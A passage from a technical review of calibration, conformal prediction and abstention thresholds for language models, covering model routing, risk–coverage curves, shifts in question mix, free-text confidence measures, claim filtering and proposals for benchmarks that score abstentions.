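Across the six limits tested, the coverage rule clearly exceeded the limit in 13 of 18 settings. The risk-controlled rule exceeded it slightly in two, by no more than chance would explain. The coverage rule let through the most errors at the strictest limit, because a higher coverage target means accepting more formulas, including more wrong ones.

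This failure comes from applying a coverage threshold to single answers, and the ordinary singleton rule can't fail in the same way. With a fixed list of labels, the share of all cases that are wrong singletons never exceeds the miss rate, so the singleton rule does control the joint risk. The comparison also depended on the translation model. With a fine-tuned model that made fewer errors, the coverage rule exceeded the limit in only two of 18 settings.

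Limiting the joint risk, the share of all cases that are answered and wrong, does not by itself limit the selective error, the share of answered cases that are wrong. On the hardest instructions, the fine-tuned model was wrong 30.9% of the time. With a limit of 10%, the risk-controlled rule rejected about 23% of its formulas and reduced the joint risk to 8.8%, which makes the selective error about 11.4%. With GPT-5.2 and all difficulty levels together, the rule accepted only 34.7% of formulas under the same limit. If the joint risk reached 10% there, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong.

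Tied scores can make an error limit unreachable. Agreement among five translations has only five possible values, so many wrong formulas get the top score, and the system must accept or reject all formulas with that score together. With GPT-5.2, the lowest achievable limit was 27% using agreement alone and about 5% when agreement was combined with the back-translation score.

### Routing between models

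A system with two models can let a small one answer when it is confident, pass other cases to a larger one, and abstain if neither is confident enough. If each model's threshold is fitted separately, with a 5% limit on errors among answered cases, the larger model may exceed its limit. It receives only the cases that the small one couldn't answer, which tend to be harder than the cases used to fit its threshold.

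Suppose the small model answers 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 30 wrong, or 5%. The larger model answers 200 of the remaining 400 and gets 30 wrong, or 15%. The system is then wrong on 60 of its 800 answers, a selective error of 7.5%. Wang, Aniri and colleagues found that choosing the thresholds separately led the system to exceed the error limit in this way on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. They recommend choosing both thresholds together by applying LEC's condition to the system's total errors and answers.

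With a 5% limit, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3% of the questions, and LLaMA-3.1-8B alone answered about 33.4%. Together they answered 33.9%, hardly more than LLaMA alone, and LLaMA still had to run on the roughly 83% of questions that Qwen did not answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 50.7% alone and 51.0% when paired with LLaMA. In both pairs, routing reduced the number of calls to LLaMA but answered few more questions than the better model did alone.

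### Risk–coverage curves

An evaluation can show the selective error at every answer rate instead of at one threshold. The developer sorts the test cases by confidence, lets the program answer more and more of them, starting with the most confident, and plots the selective error against the answer rate. The result is a risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the answer rate. For the 1,000 scans, the selective error is 2.0% at an answer rate of 30%, 3.0% at 50% and 4.8% at 75%. At 100%, it equals the program's ordinary error rate.

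The curve depends only on how the confidences order the cases, so temperature scaling a two-label model doesn't change it. The constant forecaster gives every case the same confidence, so its curve is flat.

Many papers report the area under the curve (AURC), which is the selective error averaged over all answer rates. Lower is better, but two curves can cross, so the program with the lower AURC may be worse at the answer rate a hospital uses. Another summary is the highest answer rate at which accuracy stays above a chosen level. Saka found large differences on this measure between methods that ranked the court cases about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.83. At 95% accuracy, the system could answer almost no cases using Opus's own probability, but 42% using a simple word-frequency model with the combining formulas. These figures may be optimistic because Saka recalibrated the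 scores on the same 200 cases used to plot the curves.

The left end of a curve is noisy because few cases are answered there. At an answer rate of 5% on 1,000 test cases, only 50 are answered, so a single error adds two percentage points to the error rate. A developer who uses the curve to choose a threshold also needs the same correction for chance as before.

### When hard cases become more common

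One threshold for all cases can stop working when the mix of cases changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used 1,172 school science questions and a 10% limit on selective error. They fitted a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The table shows how often the selective error was above the limit in 500 trials:

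| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Salem and colleagues used the model's own confidence to decide which questions were hard, which could have exaggerated the effect. But when they sorted the questions by a different model's confidence, a single threshold still failed in 31 to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2 to 7%.

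They also developed a method that guarantees the limit for all groups at once. It uses a stricter bound for each group and falls back on a broader group's threshold when the narrower group's threshold rejects a case or can't be certified. When the mix didn't change, the method had no failures for Qwen or Llama, but Qwen's answer rate fell from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama's from 69.5% to 47.5%. Their selective error was about 2%, so the method withheld many answers that a 10% limit would have allowed.

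Even without a change in the mix, the error with a single threshold exceeded the limit in 9 to 11% of trials, although the bound should fail at most 5% of the time. A small holdout set, which Salem and colleagues blame, should only make the system abstain more, because a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. More likely causes are that they searched 100 thresholds without correcting for it and measured the error on small test sets, where chance alone can push it over the limit. Similarly, with Saka's thresholds, the error for the rarer outcome, "no violation", exceeded its limit in 46% of splits.

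Changing the prompt can make an abstention threshold as unreliable as changing the mix of questions can. When Salem and colleagues kept Qwen's threshold but asked the model to reason step by step, its selective error rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Refitting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the error to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell from 67% to 36%.

Refitting requires enough accurate new labels. When Llama was moved to the science questions from a harder benchmark, 25 labelled questions were too few to certify any threshold. With 50, it could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500, 70%. Wrong labels in the holdout set mostly made the system too cautious, because they made right answers look like errors. With 10% of the labels wrong, Qwen's answer rate dropped from 85% to 8.5%.

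Another option is to screen out unfamiliar inputs before the model answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues did this for the temporal-logic translator by comparing each instruction with familiar ones. When they fitted the threshold on medium instructions and switched to hard ones, the screen reduced the joint risk from 12.3% to 7.6%, below the 10% limit. When they fitted it on hard instructions and switched to medium ones, the medium instructions didn't look unusual enough to reject, and the joint risk was 15.1% with or without the screen.

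## Confidence and prediction sets for free-text answers

When a language model answers in free text, there is no fixed list of labels, and the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE still works in principle, because it needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Both the confidence and the mark are harder to define for free text.

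The mark comes from a grader, which may be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.9 and 90 are right, but the grader rejects ten of the right ones because of their wording. The measured accuracy is then 80% and the measured ECE is 0.10, even though the model is calibrated. Exact matching against a list of accepted answers tends to cause this error. A rule that accepts any text containing the expected answer can accept answers it should reject, such as "either Canberra or Sydney".

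### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks as the text gets longer. For ten tokens at 0.9 each, it is about 0.35. Many researchers therefore adjust for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in this example. The two measures can produce very different ECEs for the same answers.

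Neither version is the probability that the answer is right. If a model would write "Canberra" with probability 0.5 and "It's Canberra" with probability 0.4, it gives the answer a total of 0.9, but no single text gets more than 0.5. A model with perfect probabilities would therefore look underconfident if its confidence were measured on whole texts. The P(True) method avoids this by asking the model whether a proposed answer is true and reading the probability of the token "True". This turns the problem into one with two labels, like the spam filter.

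A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even when the provider reveals no probabilities. ECE then measures the calibration of these stated numbers, which may not match the model's token probabilities. *Not One Belief* (2026) compared stated confidence with P(True) in the same conversations. P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it changed mainly when the model encountered a contradiction. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the length of the conversation rather than the evidence.

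The third source of confidence is agreement among repeated answers. The developer asks the model the same question ten times, groups the replies by meaning and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If this confidence is well calibrated, about 80% of the majority answers are right among questions where eight of ten replies agree. Ten samples allow only ten possible values, so each can have its own bin. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the wrong answer gets a confidence of 100%.

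None of the three measures is reliably best at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested them on six question sets with Gemma-3-4B, a small model. The average AUROC was 0.66 for length-adjusted token probabilities, 0.63 for a measure of how widely the samples spread over different meanings, and about 0.58 for P(True). On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, P(True) scored highest, at 0.70, and the measure of spread scored 0.44, which is worse than chance.

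### The sampling temperature and the fitted temperature

The sampling temperature divides the logits before the model draws each token, so it changes both what the model writes and how often its samples agree. If a model gives one-word answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, about 80% of its samples give the more likely answer at a sampling temperature of 1 and about 94% at 0.5, though the model itself has not changed. The fitted temperature applies after the text is written and changes only the confidence. A developer who uses agreement to measure confidence should therefore choose the sampling temperature first, and refit the second temperature if the sampling temperature changes.

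As with a classifier that returns only probabilities, temperature scaling doesn't need the logits. The developer treats a stated confidence p as the probability of "right" in a two-label problem and converts it to log-odds:

z = ln(p / (1 − p)), new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

At T = 2, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.81. But a stated 0.30 becomes 0.40, which increases the calibration error if the model is also overconfident at 0.30. A stated 1.00 has infinite log-odds and stays at 1.00, so the developer has to cap such values first, perhaps at 0.99. The same formula works for agreement.

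Platt scaling can also correct the low end because it adds a constant. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) apply Platt scaling to P(True) in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using the difference between the logits for "True" and "False" as z.

### Calibration results for recent models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each, and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol got 82.9% right with an average confidence of 98.5. That gap means its ECE is at least 0.156, however the answers are binned. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more, so a threshold of 75 would have accepted most of them. The grader accepted replies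 that contained the expected answer, and Sánchez's audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depend on that choice.

On a simpler chart-reading quiz in the same paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% right, with average confidences of 97.9 and 89.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 97.8, but got only 84.3% right.

Models with the same ECE can differ in calibration at the confidence levels a threshold selects. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. At the highest confidence level, however, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A system that acts only on answers at that level could rely on GPT-5.2's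 confidence far more than on Gemini 3.1's.

Language models that check text for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) are also overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna. For what the paper calls decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. A model's ECE on one task is therefore weak evidence of its ECE on another.

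Models can look much better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103 on the version that runs from 0 to 1. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Yet the same two models had calibration errors of 46% and 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where most questions have no answer options. The exam is also much harder, so the format may not be the main reason for the difference.

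Training can lower ECE while making confidence less useful for choosing which answers to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT on the TriviaQA dataset. CalibSFT cut the ECE of stated confidence from 36.9% to 15.2%, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Combining CalibSFT with a reinforcement-learning method improved both measures, giving an ECE of 10.7% and an AUROC of 0.82.

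### Sets of sampled answers

Conformal prediction normally scores every possible label, which can't be done when the number of possible answers is unlimited. The usual substitute is to score only answers sampled from the model. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six replies mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Each answer's score is the share of replies with a more common answer, so the scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.9. If the threshold from the holdout set is 0.7, the prediction set is {Canberra, Sydney}.

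The threshold again comes from the holdout set, based on the score of the group that matches each question's accepted answer. Coverage is limited when some questions have no matching group. If the right answer appears among the samples for only 800 of 1,000 questions, keeping every group gives 80% coverage, so no threshold can reach 90%, and a system with a 90% target returns everything it sampled.

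*MiRD* (2026) splits the misses into those where the model never sampled a right answer and those where the threshold removed it. A 70% coverage target on the 1,000 questions allows 300 misses. The model never sampled a right answer for 200 questions, so the threshold may remove the right answer from only 100 of the other 800. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore offers its guarantee only for miss rates above a minimum that depends on the sampling.

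Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured this ceiling on six question sets. Each model rephrased or clarified a question five ways and answered each version ten times, at sampling temperatures of 0.7 and 0.5. A program then grouped the 50 answers by the similarity of their numerical representations. The table shows coverage with a 90% target on four of the sets:

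| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

Across all six datasets, only two of the 18 combinations reached 90% coverage. In 16 of the combinations, coverage equalled the share of questions with a right answer among the samples. The prediction sets were also short. Qwen's sets for SimpleQA averaged 1.77 groups, yet 63% of them lacked the right answer, so a short set of sampled answers is not evidence that the model knows the answer.

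More samples help only if the model sometimes gets the question right. If it is right 5% of the time, ten samples have a 40% chance of including a right answer, and 50 samples have a 92% chance. Larger models helped a little in Azizi's tests, where the share of questions with a right answer among the samples rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B.

One way around the ceiling is to promise 90% coverage only for questions where a right answer is among the samples. If the ceiling is 80%, this guarantees only 72% coverage across all questions, and users can't tell which questions the 90% applies to. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would include a right answer. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions the classifier selected, which was higher than the 65% overall but still well short of 90%.

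Another option is to add a label meaning "the right answer may not be here" and count it as a hit when the right answer is missing. In a separate test, Azizi's version reached 92.4% by this looser standard. But it added the label to 45.9% of questions, and the label was correct only 57% of the time.

### Conformal abstention

A system that returns only one answer can use a conformal threshold to decide whether to answer. In the method of Xu and colleagues, the developer chooses an answer rate, say 50%, and scores the model's uncertainty on each holdout question. The developer then sets the threshold so that about half of the scores fall below it. If new questions are exchangeable with the holdout questions, the system will answer at least 50% of them on average. Setting the threshold doesn't require graded answers, and it doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

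A second formula gives a lower bound on accuracy among the answered questions. The bound is the share of correct holdout answers that pass the threshold, times the model's overall accuracy, divided by the share of questions answered. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 holdout questions right, and 400 of those 600 answers pass a threshold that accepts half of the questions. The bound is then about (400/600) × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.80.

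The bound is essentially the accuracy observed among the accepted holdout answers, 400 out of 500. The proof treats the model's accuracy on the holdout set as its true accuracy, so the bound doesn't allow for the possibility that the model did unusually well on that set by chance. Measured accuracy exceeded the bound in Xu and colleagues' tests, but a developer who needs a high-probability guarantee should use a method that accounts for sampling error, such as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

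The main experiment used Gemma-3-4B on six datasets, with 1,000 random splits into holdout and test questions. Xu and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate confidence from changes in the model's internal representations as it wrote each token. Averaged over answer rates from 10 to 90%, 75.0% of the answers given were right, more than with any rival score. The program learned from a large share of the labelled data, so its average AUROC of 0.79 isn't directly comparable with the 0.66 for raw token probabilities.

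Terven and colleagues also improved abstention by learning a better score, though without a conformal guarantee. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, replacing the original model's recalibrated P(True) with the learned score raised the answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the selective error from 23.0% to 14.5%. Right answers rose from about 16% to 26% of all questions, while wrong answers stayed at about 4.5%.

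The improvement didn't carry over fully to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Terven and colleagues kept the calibration they had fitted on TriviaQA and used a score that penalises errors. On that score, the new selector beat P(True) but did worse than a system that never answered.

A second model can also be used to decide when to abstain. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model defend its answer while another challenged it, and kept only answers that the second model accepted without revision. On multiple-choice science questions, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini together answered 43% of the questions, and 97.6% of those answers were right. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, some weaker pairs were at least as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

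### Filtering single claims

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain a false statement. Claim filtering splits the answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits the formal set-up to work published in 2024 by Mohri and Hashimoto and by Cherian and colleagues.

To set the threshold with 99 holdout answers and a 90% target, the developer records the confidence of the most confident false claim in each answer, or zero if there is none. The 90th smallest of these values is the threshold, and the system keeps only claims above it. By the usual rank argument, at least 90% of new answers will contain no false claims after this filtering. If the threshold is 0.85 and an answer has claims at 0.97, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.60, the system keeps the first two.

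*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the claims that survive filtering as a prediction set. Unlike an ordinary prediction set, which becomes safer as it grows, this one becomes safer as claims are removed, and an empty answer is always safe. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a filter can meet its target yet keep too few claims to be useful. The share of claims kept therefore matters as much here as set size does for a classifier.

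The guarantee also depends on who labels the claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model documents to draw on. It used GPT-5 nano both to split answers into claims and to label each claim as factual or not. Here, a 90% target means that GPT-5 nano would find no false claims in 90% of answers, and false claims that it labels as factual don't count against the target.

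*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labelled claims more strictly. Its verifier marked each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counted as true. One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, 60 questions that require combining several documents, and 100 random splits, with targets of 90% and 95%. Sixty questions are very few for a 95% target. If half of them form the holdout set, the threshold for that target is the highest of the 30 holdout values, so a single confident false claim determines how much the system deletes from every answer.

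### What evaluations should report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score alongside the main score, and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Most benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong, so this mainly requires recording the model's confidence in each answer. They want this reporting to start now for short answers, mathematics and code, while research continues on how to define confidence and correctness for longer text.

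They rate AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems wrong for systems that abstain, since recalibrating the language models in Grimbly's test did not increase the number of questions they could safely answer.

The other proposal is to change the main score so that abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that a random guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Adding a calibration column wouldn't remove the incentive to guess if people still ranked models by accuracy. Ravikumar wants benchmarks to score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, report how often each model abstains, and break results down by capability. He also wants calibration measures, so the two proposals are compatible.

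One leaderboard already works roughly this way. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. According to Ravikumar, only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. Artificial Analysis later removed the questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads the resulting *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67 on a scale from −100 to 100.

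A single score of this kind sets the same confidence threshold for every user. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A hospital with a threshold of 75% would need a penalty for wrong answers three times as large.

The score can also hide how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon.
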